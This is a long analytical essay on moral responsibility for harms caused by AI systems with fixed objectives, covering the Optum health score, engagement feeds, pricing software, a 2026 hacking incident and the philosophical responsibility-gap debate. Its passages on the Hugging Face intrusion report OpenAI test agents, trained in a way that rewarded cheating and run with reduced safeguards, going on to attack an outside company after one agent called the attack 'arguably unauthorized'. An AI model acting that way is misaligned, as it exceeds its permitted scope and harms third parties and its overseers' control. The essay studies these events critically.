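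Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Whether OpenAI broke the law is unsettled. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins points out that hacking offences depend on someone knowingly breaking in. OpenAI's staff don't appear to have chosen Hugging Face as a target or known about the attack while it was happening.

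Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* reports that members of a US Senate subcommittee sent letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026 seeking answers about the breach. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) notes that a spokesperson declined to say more, so it is unclear whether the inquiry covers the breach. Technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before the confirmation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. Neither inquiry had a public outcome in early October 2026.

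### What the systems were told, and what people knew

The harmful behaviour's score on the objective doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, so the table lists the two separately.

| Case | Did the harmful behaviour score well? | Did people know about this kind of harm beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Health score | Yes | Yes. Researchers had known for about 20 years that equally ill Black patients received less spending |
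| Engagement feed | Yes | Partly. Earlier studies had linked angry and hostile posts to engagement, but lasting harm is still in dispute |
| Pricing programs | Yes | Partly. Economists knew that firms could keep prices high without an agreement, but had little evidence that simple learning programs would |
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, although training had rewarded similar cheating | Yes for cheating, and OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet in May |

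The health score, the feed and the pricing programs all did what their objectives rewarded, but their owners wanted different things. Optum could come closer to its stated goal of finding people with complex needs by replacing its label. A petrol station owner who wants more profit and gets it has no faulty proxy to fix. Changing the objective to benefit drivers would mean asking the owner to accept less profit, which owners rarely do unless competition or the law forces them.

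Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's agents had followed orders. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to describing an AI as "going rogue", because people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, says that the agents carried out the hack by themselves, as far as anyone can tell. Cools is right about who made the important decisions, but he overstates how closely the system followed its instructions. OpenAI had asked for attacks on the test's own software, and one agent's written reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before the agents went ahead. Still, the fact that the agents acted without orders doesn't excuse OpenAI, which had chosen the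 rewards, the test and the reduced safeguards.

People can know about a kind of harm without expecting a particular event. OpenAI's staff could know that agents under test might cheat, and that some had already reached the internet, without predicting that 700 agents would attack Hugging Face. Studies of unequal medical spending didn't mention Optum's program, but they gave anyone who planned to use spending as a measure of need a specific reason to compare the scores with patients' health. There is no public evidence that Optum's staff had read those studies, and the industry's usual accuracy test gave them no reason to look.

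Checking for harm was much harder in some cases than in others. Optum, which made the score, already had the records it needed, since it repeated the researchers' analysis on them when asked. Twitter would have had to survey its users, as Milli and colleagues did with 806 people in two weeks. OpenAI had its agents' written reasoning, but it needed better monitoring and hindsight to pick out the behaviour that mattered. A petrol station owner could compare margins before and after installing the software, but a rise would look like the result the owner had paid for.

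## Whether anyone is morally responsible for harm nobody foresaw

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and nobody at Optum decided to keep a particular sick patient out of a care programme. In both cases, people set an objective and the system did harm while pursuing it. Blame normally requires that someone could reasonably have foreseen the result, so some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning systems cause.

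### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name in 2004, when he worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what caused it.
2. A learning machine changes its own behaviour as it operates, so its maker and its operator can neither predict nor control the particular act that does harm.
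3. Neither of them is therefore to blame for that harm.
4. Nobody else had more knowledge or control than they did.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias compares learning machines with simpler products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user would expect that. A learning machine fits neither pattern, since it isn't defective and no manual can list everything it will do.

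Some of his examples have a fixed objective. In one, a lift system in an office tower learns to minimise waiting and travel time. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that overall waiting time will approach its minimum, but can't predict what the lifts will do on a given morning. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child and injures him.

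The lift's maker can foresee more than Matthias allows. Suppose 99 passengers wait 30 seconds each and one waits half an hour. The average wait is 47.7 seconds, which is lower than if all 100 passengers waited 50 seconds. Anyone who works through the objective in this way can see that a system that minimises the average wait could strand someone, even without knowing who or when. They can then add a heavy penalty for any wait over five minutes.

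Matthias rejects an appeal to statistics because a statistical fact doesn't guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But people blame one another without any such guarantee. A driver who speeds past a school can't know which child, if any, will step into the road, but he is still to blame if he hits one. Matthias also writes that the creator of a reinforcement learning system must "explicitly permit" errors so that the system can improve. A person who knowingly permits errors has foreseen that some will occur. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without adequate warnings, but he sets this aside as a different point.

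Step 2 also covers fewer systems than it seems to. Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Ben's lender could finish training its model, then test it on old records before refusing anyone.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and the commander who sent it didn't choose the victims. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use these weapons, since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

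Sparrow's conclusion partly undermines the claim that nobody is to blame. If it is wrong to deploy a system when nobody can answer for what it does, then whoever deploys one has done something wrong. That person may be to blame for deploying it, even if it would be unfair to blame them for each death as though they had ordered it.

### What goes missing besides blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

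| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving a self-driving car that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to the people it affects | A doctor who can't tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis with the help of software |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to a forum | A welfare agency whose private contractor can't or won't explain its software's mistakes |
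| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able and willing to do it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' well-being are not her concern |

One of these gaps can occur without the others. For example, a hospital might know who was careless and still be unable to explain a diagnosis. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the gaps also occur with systems that don't learn, and that bureaucracies produced them long before AI.

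The active responsibility gap matters most for fixed objectives because it can produce the culpability gap. If nobody at the video company thinks that protecting viewers' sleep is their job, nobody will look for harm to it, and afterwards each of them can truthfully say that they didn't foresee any. That is a poor excuse if they could easily have found out, because accepting it would reward the company for not looking.

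Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to care when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. An angry public may also settle on a scapegoat.

### Replies that keep the responsibility with people

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, which include asking people for their reasons as well as blaming them, so the other practices remain when blame would be unfair. The teenager who became ill after watching dieting videos could still demand that the video site's operator explain the feed and change it.

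Tigard's reply is still about responsibility, though it may seem to replace blame with something milder, because Matthias himself lists the ability to explain one's intentions and beliefs as one meaning of responsibility. Matthias then requires control for responsibility in general, but a person can explain why they chose an objective without having controlled everything that followed. Tigard's point therefore counts against the broad claim that nobody is responsible, but leaves open the narrower claim that nobody is to blame.

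Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame, but deny that this is a moral problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recount their argument, bridges occasionally collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution, and society can accept this if the builders have made the risk as low as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have established standards of care for bridges, whereas people still disagree about the standard for AI.

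That objection is strongest for new kinds of system. It is weaker where a precaution is easy and fairly obvious, such as checking whether a score meant to find sick patients does find them. Optum's program also fails Simpson and Müller's own test, because its errors fell mainly on Black patients and a different label would have reduced that risk considerably.

Another reply, from Porter's (2021) doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, is that people who choose to delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for what it does, even when they no longer know or control the details. This applies to those who design and approve the system and to those who put it to use. Their responsibility opens them to moral assessment but doesn't by itself make them blameworthy. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their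 assessment of the risk, or if they took the risk for a purpose that didn't justify it.

Porter gives the example of a robot that helps care-home residents stand up and adjusts its pressure and speed to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter treats this as a harm that nobody was negligent in failing to foresee. On Porter's account, the manager and developers are still responsible for it, but they may not be blameworthy, because they were trying to help residents and spare staff exhausting work.

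The same test is harder for the video company to pass. Keeping people watching for another forty minutes is a weak justification for risking teenagers' health. For Porter, the choice of objective bears directly on blame because it is good evidence of why the company took the risk. Matthias could object that Porter simply makes an exception to his first step, but the exception is reasonable because people who delegate know in advance that they will no longer watch every action.

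In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) calls the gap "a mirage" for a different reason. The argument concerns large language models trained on human feedback, but it applies at least as well to simpler systems with one objective. Sarma argues that a system responds to norms only if there are some boundaries it will never trade away and it stops when it is about to cross one. An optimiser puts everything on a single scale, so if accuracy adds 100 points to its reward, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction.

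Sarma concludes that an optimiser can't bear responsibility, so people bear all of it. Designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers for where and how they use the system, and operators for checking its output. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed citations to court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking ChatGPT to confirm that they were real. On Sarma's account, the lawyers' mistake was treating ChatGPT as a witness.

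This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't close Matthias's gap, because he never said that the machine shared the blame. Lightning can't be responsible for a fire either, but that doesn't mean somebody else is. To hold a person responsible, Sarma must also claim that these failures are predictable results of the design. If designers can know that an optimiser will sacrifice whatever scores too little, they can foresee the kind of harm, and that gives a real basis for blaming them.

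Sarma's account of optimisation also has to allow for designers ruling out some choices entirely. AlphaZero never considers an illegal move, however many points it might win, because its designers removed illegal moves from the options. Sarma would call this management from outside rather than norm-responsiveness. That seems right, and it adds to the designer's responsibility. The video site's designers, for example, could block certain videos for children altogether instead of subtracting points for showing them.

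### Owing an account without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (September 2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues defend what they call strict moral answerability, the view that a person whose role includes guarding against a type of harm owes an explanation when that harm occurs, even if they did nothing wrong. The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

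The main example is a research leader whose AI agent manages her email. It declines so many meetings that one of her students loses access to supervision. The student can demand an answer. The research leader might show that the refusals were justified, or admit that they were wrong but show that she couldn't reasonably have known about the problem. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither. She might also deny that the agent caused the problem, or argue that it fell outside her role. But she can't dismiss the demand by saying she doesn't know how the agent weighed each request.

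The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what reflects their own judgement. If a harm was unforeseeable, they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and they may have no policy to revise afterwards. Kiener replies that a person can have that opportunity earlier. A research leader who can't foresee that a particular manuscript will leak can still take precautions against leaks, for the same reasons that count against the leak itself.

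On this account, the video site owes the teenager an explanation even if nobody there could have predicted her illness, because it could have taken precautions against harm to children. "We maximised minutes watched" would be inadequate. Baum and colleagues require people to state the reasons behind the limits they set, and reject arrangements that hide those reasons behind "an opaque optimisation target". If people can't properly oversee a system, they should postpone using it.

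Baum and colleagues wrote their account for an individual supervising AI agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers an organisation in that role. Most fixed objectives belong to companies, so somebody would have to decide who speaks for the company and whether that person's answer is enough.

The other limit is that nobody can guard against a type of harm they have no reason to suspect. Strict answerability doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular event, but someone must still have been able to recognise the type of harm. It also gives the victim less than blame would, since the student may receive a full and honest explanation and learn that nobody did anything wrong.

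### Sanctions on the system itself

If no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm, a court might act against the AI system itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical purposes, and argues that they can assign the parts separately. A court could then sanction an AI system without granting it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

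Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model for dealing with AI agents that cause harm. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so claimants can sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, a court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its funds or stop its software.

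Letting claimants proceed against the AI system itself, as they can against a ship, would help when they can't find its owner, but Optum, Twitter and OpenAI were easy to find. Shutting down Optum's program would have cost Optum money, and a court can impose that cost on the company directly. Ship arrest also works partly because ships are valuable. If a company could put its scoring system into a separate legal entity with little money, making that entity liable for the harm might protect the company and leave the victim with nothing.

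A sanction can change how some systems behave, but only if their objective includes the penalty. A pricing program that maximises profit may learn to avoid fines if someone subtracts them from the profit used as its reward. A feed that maximises minutes watched won't react to a fine unless someone changes its objective, and that person could make the same change without the system being prosecuted.

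Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers holding AI agents responsible for crimes but finds this unsatisfying on practical grounds. Krook would instead make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and hold developers liable for public harm and systemic risks. This proposal again makes responsibility depend partly on what people could know about a kind of risk.

### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

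The developers of Tom's robot had no reason to think about lawnmowers, but they knew that a machine that lifts people might pull too hard. They could have fitted a mechanical limit on its force, and a low enough limit would have protected Tom whatever made the robot pull too hard. When one precaution covers a whole category of accidents, failing to predict the exact accident is a weak excuse for leaving the precaution out.

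People can describe a category of harm as broadly as they like. Developers can always foresee that software might harm someone, and if that were enough for blame, every developer would be to blame for every accident. A more reasonable standard requires knowledge specific enough for a person to know what to check or change.

Optum's health score meets that standard. The company's staff couldn't have named the patients who would miss out on extra care, but they could have learned from long-standing research on unequal medical spending what to check, and they had the records to check it.

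Optum was following industry practice, and its staff may never have read that research. Both points reduce the blame but don't remove it. A company that sells a tool for finding people with complex needs can reasonably be expected to ask whether some of those people have trouble getting care. The case for some blame is therefore strong, although it is unclear which people at Optum should bear it.

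It would be unfair to blame a petrol station owner who installed pricing software in 2017 if the software learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues showed only in 2020 that simple learning programs could teach themselves to do this. The owner could have foreseen that customers might pay more, but that is true of almost any attempt to raise profits, and it gave the owner no particular reason to suspect the software.

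The company that made the software had a better chance of finding out. It could have run two copies against each other, as the economists later did, but there was little evidence then that it needed to. That excuse has become much weaker since 2020. A company that sells similar software today without running such a test may deserve blame, even though skipping the test was excusable in 2017.

Philosophers still disagree about what someone is to blame for when they foresee the kind of harm but not the particular harm. Two companies might sell the same untested health score to different hospitals. Doctors at the first hospital notice the errors and correct them, while patients at the second miss out on care. If blame is for taking a careless risk, both companies deserve it equally. If it is for the harm itself, only the second company deserves it, even though the companies differed only in luck.

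Matthias's argument is most persuasive on the second view, since neither company controlled what happened at the hospital. On the first view, it is weak when applied to companies that ignored a known kind of harm. Ordinary judgements don't settle the matter, because most people blame a speeding driver who hits a child far more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely.

### Whether compensation can replace blame

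A law that made the video site pay for the teenager's treatment regardless of fault would help her, because she would no longer have to prove what the head of product knew. But an insurer could pay her bills without anybody at the company admitting a mistake or changing the objective.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list compensation as one function of blame, alongside expressing condemnation, reinforcing shared norms and discouraging similar conduct. Compensation can also discourage harmful conduct if it is large enough. If the site earns £5 million from the extra viewing and pays £1 million to the people it harms, it has a financial reason to continue. A larger payment could remove that reason, but the company might still regard it as a business expense rather than a response to wrongdoing.

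Some of the demand for blame may be misplaced. If a care home took every reasonable precaution and Tom was still hurt, there may be no wrongdoing to admit. Compensation and an explanation may then be all he can fairly ask for. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question from answerability, so their account doesn't establish who should compensate him.

Nyholm and Lang, writing about AI systems in healthcare whose workings people can't inspect, argue that the people involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for harms for which they are not, strictly speaking, to blame. A hospital manager might apologise to a patient, investigate what happened and promise to change the system, even though nobody had been careless. Many patients would probably value this more than compensation alone.

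The proposal relies on people to volunteer, but a manager who fears a lawsuit may refuse to apologise, and a company that profits from its objective has a reason not to examine it too closely. The teenager's parents might reasonably want both the money and an admission that the feed should never have worked that way. A rule that requires only payment gives the company little reason to admit that.

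## Dividing responsibility among designers, deployers, supervisors and users

When several people contribute to a harm, each can blame someone else. UnitedHealth said that the most important information about a patient was what the doctor knew, while a doctor could answer that she had no part in choosing what the health score measured. Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, lists this problem of *many hands* as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that all four also hinder accountability for systems that learn from data.

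The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody knew enough to deserve blame, because the parties may have known enough between them. In the case of the teenager who became ill after watching dieting videos, the software firm's engineers may have known that the model supplies more of whatever a viewer lingers on, and the video site's staff may have known that many of its viewers were fourteen. Neither fact is alarming alone, but anyone who knew both could have predicted trouble. If neither company asked the other, neither foresaw the harm, although one email would have given them the information they needed. What a company could have known should therefore include what it could have learned from its supplier or customer.

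### Hilbert's layers and questions

Hilbert, who studies communication and data science at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to sort the people involved. He divides the making and use of an AI system into five layers, numbered from 0, and looks for the human decisions in each. The last column of the table applies his layers to the health score.

| Layer | Who acts, according to Hilbert | The health score |
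|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investors and AI developers | Optum chose to predict cost |
| 1. Training | AI developers | Optum trained the program on insurance claims |
| 2. Deployment | Providers and deployers | The hospital chose the cut-off scores for its care programme |
| 3. Use | End users | Doctors decided whom to enrol |
| 4. Care after deployment | End users and operators | Somebody needed to check whether the sickest patients were getting places |

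Hilbert then puts three questions to each party, which he takes from existing law and ordinary moral reasoning.

1. Attribution: was the decision this party's own, and how specifically did the party intend the output that followed?
2. Causation: did the decision help to cause the harm, was that kind of harm foreseeable, and would a reasonable alternative design have reduced it?
3. Apportionment: what share of the responsibility does the party bear?

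Optum does badly on the first two questions. It chose the cost label when a better one was available. The hospital chose to rely on the score, and its doctors corrected little of the error. The third question is harder because Hilbert doesn't explain how to turn these answers into shares of responsibility. He says the shares should be proportional to the answers and courts can use their normal rules for comparing fault. Two judges could agree on every fact above, yet one could assign Optum 80% of the responsibility and the other 50%.

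Hilbert explains the degrees of intent with dice. A manufacturer of a one-sided die knows which face will come up. A manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds, so it is less culpable for any particular roll but still responsible for the odds. Suppose harm follows whenever someone rolls the same number five times in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is 6/7,776, or about 0.08%. If 10,000 customers each roll five times, the manufacturer should expect about eight to be harmed, though it can't know which eight. He thinks a clear warning might then shift responsibility to the customers.

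That works for people who choose to take the risk, but less well for scoring systems, where the person at risk is often not a user. Ben never operated the lender's model, and the patients never saw their scores. Hilbert's table also makes users and operators responsible for care after deployment, although Optum was much better placed to check than any one doctor. For a feed that maximises engagement, he divides responsibility between the company and its viewers, or their parents if the viewers are children. But the company built the feed to find whatever keeps a viewer watching, so it can hardly treat her continued viewing as a free choice that reduces its own share of the responsibility.

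### Does the chain of intent ever break?

Hilbert claims that people can trace every output of a machine-learning system back to human intentions. The chain, he writes, "is never broken; it is only more or less attenuated". He allows one exception, a system that could replace its own objective with one that owed nothing to human input, but he says no existing system can do this. If one model supplies the reward for training another, he regards the chain as longer but still whole, because someone chose the first model's instructions.

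This is hard to dispute as a claim about causes, but it is true of every other manufactured thing, including bridges that collapse. Tracing causes may do little to settle who is responsible. In the CarCorp project, an investigator could trace the definition of a "quality" lead back to everyone who had shaped it and still find nobody at fault, because each had made a reasonable adjustment to the others' work.

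Hilbert partly accepts this. He makes culpability depend on what each party knew or should have known, and he requires that the category of harm was foreseeable. His framework therefore depends mainly on foreseeability, and pointing to an unbroken chain doesn't answer Matthias, who never denied that people build learning machines. Tracing the chain does identify people who can explain a decision, which is useful, particularly at a company where nobody remembers choosing the objective.

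The Hugging Face attack also shows that the objective may be the wrong thing to examine. Hilbert describes the attack as an attempt to score higher in the test, and argues that unexpected behaviour in pursuit of a goal deepens the responsibility of whoever set the goal. But the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores. The training that had rewarded cheating and the warnings that managers didn't act on matter more here. They belong to Hilbert's layers 1 and 4.

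Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents people suing companies over these technologies. He therefore has a part in the disputes he describes, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

### The gaps Hilbert would fill

Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases but identifies four gaps. One is the supply chain. When different companies supply the data, train the model, adapt it and deploy it, an injured person may be unable to prove what each contributed. He suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must prove any claim that it owes less. Another option is a common fund, like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on every dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from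 settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund compensates injured people without determining who did what, so it would have to run alongside some other way of making companies explain their actions.

The next gap is proof, because a claimant who can't inspect a model will struggle to show which design choice harmed her. Hilbert proposes that courts presume the system was defective if the harm was of a foreseeable kind, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. This could make a large difference for systems with a fixed objective. The company knows which labels it considered and can train a model on a different one to see what changes, so Optum would have found the presumption hard to rebut.

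Hilbert also points out that product liability traditionally focuses on defects present at the time of sale, while people keep changing AI systems afterwards. He would reduce a developer's liability if a deployer had removed the developer's safeguards, and would specify who must monitor the system for problems after sale. Because lawsuits take years, he also proposes a specialist regulator with powers like those of the US agencies for medicines and consumer finance. The regulator could require approval before a high-risk system goes on the market.

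However, he would leave entertainment recommenders to ordinary lawsuits. This is odd, because elsewhere in the article he argues that 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations are potentially harmful, based on his own analysis of 151 audits. He compares this figure with the defect rates that lead to compulsory oversight of food.

### Scoring each party's responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, gives a formula for responsibility, which Hilbert does not. It starts with the usual test for a cause, which is whether the outcome would have been different if the party had acted differently. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters counts as a cause, because any one of them could have changed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, no voter counts as a cause, because no single vote could have changed the result, yet it would be strange to conclude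 that nobody caused the victory.

Their solution is to count how far each party was from being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this party's action made the difference. The party's degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + *k*)

and a party that isn't a cause at all scores 0. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a sixth could change the result, so each voter scores 1/6.

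Now suppose a company is about to release a health score. Its designer chooses the label, and two reviewers can stop the release only if both object. The designer picks the wrong label, neither reviewer objects, and sick patients lose their places. The designer alone could have prevented this, so *k* is 0 and the designer scores 1. Each reviewer could have prevented it only if the other had also objected, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2. The table shows how the scores change with the company's rules.

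| Rule for stopping the release | Designer | Each reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers must object | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Either of two reviewers can object | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three of three reviewers must object | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |

A company can make each reviewer less responsible by adding more reviewers and requiring all of them to agree before they can intervene, or fully responsible by giving each one a veto. Neither change reduces the designer's responsibility score, because the designer could have prevented the harm just as easily in every case.

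The scores don't add up to one because each compares what happened with what would have happened if one party had behaved differently, and there may be several ways to prevent the whole harm. The designer could have prevented all of it, and so could the two reviewers together. Responsibility in this sense isn't a fixed amount that people divide. The same is true of the duty to explain, which Nissenbaum treats as a crucial part of responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The designer and both reviewers can each owe the patients a full explanation, even if one of the others has already given one.

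Damages are different because the loss is a fixed sum. If the patients lost £100,000, they should receive £100,000, but the raw scores would give them twice that. A court could divide each score by the total, so that the designer pays £50,000 and each reviewer £25,000. It could also use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a total among the people who jointly produced it. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies this method to responsibility. The three people are treated as deciding one at a time, in random order, to do the right thing, and the harm is assigned to the person whose decision, together with any earlier ones, would have been enough to prevent it. That person is the designer in four of the six possible orders and each reviewer in one, so the designer owes about £66,667 and each reviewer about £16,667.

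Using the Shapley value instead of Chockler and Halpern's formula can raise the designer's share of responsibility by a third, although nobody's conduct has changed. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* gives a reason to prefer the higher figure in some cases. Suppose a manager could have stopped a harm with the help of either of two engineers, but the engineers could not have stopped it without her. Chockler and Halpern's formula assigns 1/2 to each of the three people, even though the manager was needed in both cases. The Shapley value assigns her two-thirds.

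Neither method measures fault. Chockler and Halpern say they left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. Their scores also depend on who appears in the model. If the analyst includes the hospital manager who bought the software and could have refused it, the manager scores 1 as well. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers a version of causation that takes account of what is normal, which is known to affect what people call a cause. For example, it is more natural to blame a reviewer for keeping quiet than to blame an accountant for the same silence, because objecting was the reviewer's job.

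Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge by defining a party's degree of *blame* as the responsibility it should have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

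Suppose one of the reviewers sees a 10% chance that the label will harm patients and an even chance that her colleague will object to it. If the label is harmful, her degree of responsibility for staying silent is 1 if he objects and 1/2 if he doesn't, an average of 0.75. Her blame is 10% of that, or 0.075. If she has read the research on unequal medical spending and puts the chance of harm at 80%, her blame is 0.6. She can't avoid blame by refusing to read the research, at least in law, because Chockler and Halpern accept that legal arguments may depend on what people should have known.

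Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the responsibility measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. This supports ranking the designer above the reviewers in the invented case, but it doesn't support charging anyone exactly half the cost.

### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be divided fairly at all. They consider groups of people and AI agents who affect one another, and give each member a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome. The shares can go to AI agents as well as to people. They propose four axioms:

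1. A member gets a share only if its own action affected the chance of the outcome.
2. A member's share can't exceed the probability that the outcome would occur, as that member could have judged it from its own action and information.
3. At least one member's share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to one.

The theorem concerns a feedback loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent. For example, a doctor corrects a diagnostic program, which then changes its advice to her. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how far the agent acts without human approval, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest of these products and *n* the number of members in the smallest such loop.

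Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee what the loop will produce with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no member's share can be larger than that, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − Λ). By the first axiom, nobody outside the loop can take up the rest. The fourth axiom requires a total of one, which is impossible if

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

In a loop of three, the limit on Λ is about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a hypothetical trading firm where Λ is 0.70. The shares can then total at most 3 × 0.30 = 0.90, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. They add that audits and explanations can't solve this without also making the AI agents less independent.

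The algebra is correct, but the second axiom is hard to accept. Suppose a speeding driver has a 1% chance of hitting a child, and hits one. The second axiom limits his share of responsibility to 1%, but the fourth requires the shares to total 100%, and nobody else was involved. The axioms therefore conflict even in an ordinary road accident without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga support the second axiom partly with a legal theory that liability should match the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is close to 100% for this driver, because the accident has already happened and the question is whether he caused it. They also claim that a fair division always exists below the limit, but their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least one, which is false for most accidents.

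The theorem applies to systems with a fixed objective less often than its title suggests. It doesn't apply to Ben's lender, which produces a score that a manager acts on, because there is no loop inside the decision. It also doesn't cover a loop made up entirely of AI agents, such as the message board in the Hugging Face attack. A feed is the best candidate, because the viewer reacts to the feed and the feed adjusts to the viewer. This loop has two members and a limit of 0.5, which a feed that ranks videos without anyone's approval might well exceed.

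The proof requires that nobody outside the loop had any effect on the outcome. The company that chose minutes watched as the feed's objective is outside the loop, and it could have changed the outcome by choosing a different objective. The theorem therefore applies to the feed only if the analyst treats the objective as a fixed part of the environment. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their results on 3,000 computer-generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

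They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to a group. Courts already have a rule with a similar effect. When several parties cause a harm that nobody can separate into parts, they may be *jointly and severally liable*, so the victim can recover full damages from any one of them. The victim doesn't have to wait for the parties to settle their shares.

### Supervisors who take the blame

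In practice, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. She calls such an operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

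The best-known recent example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone. US crash investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

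The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

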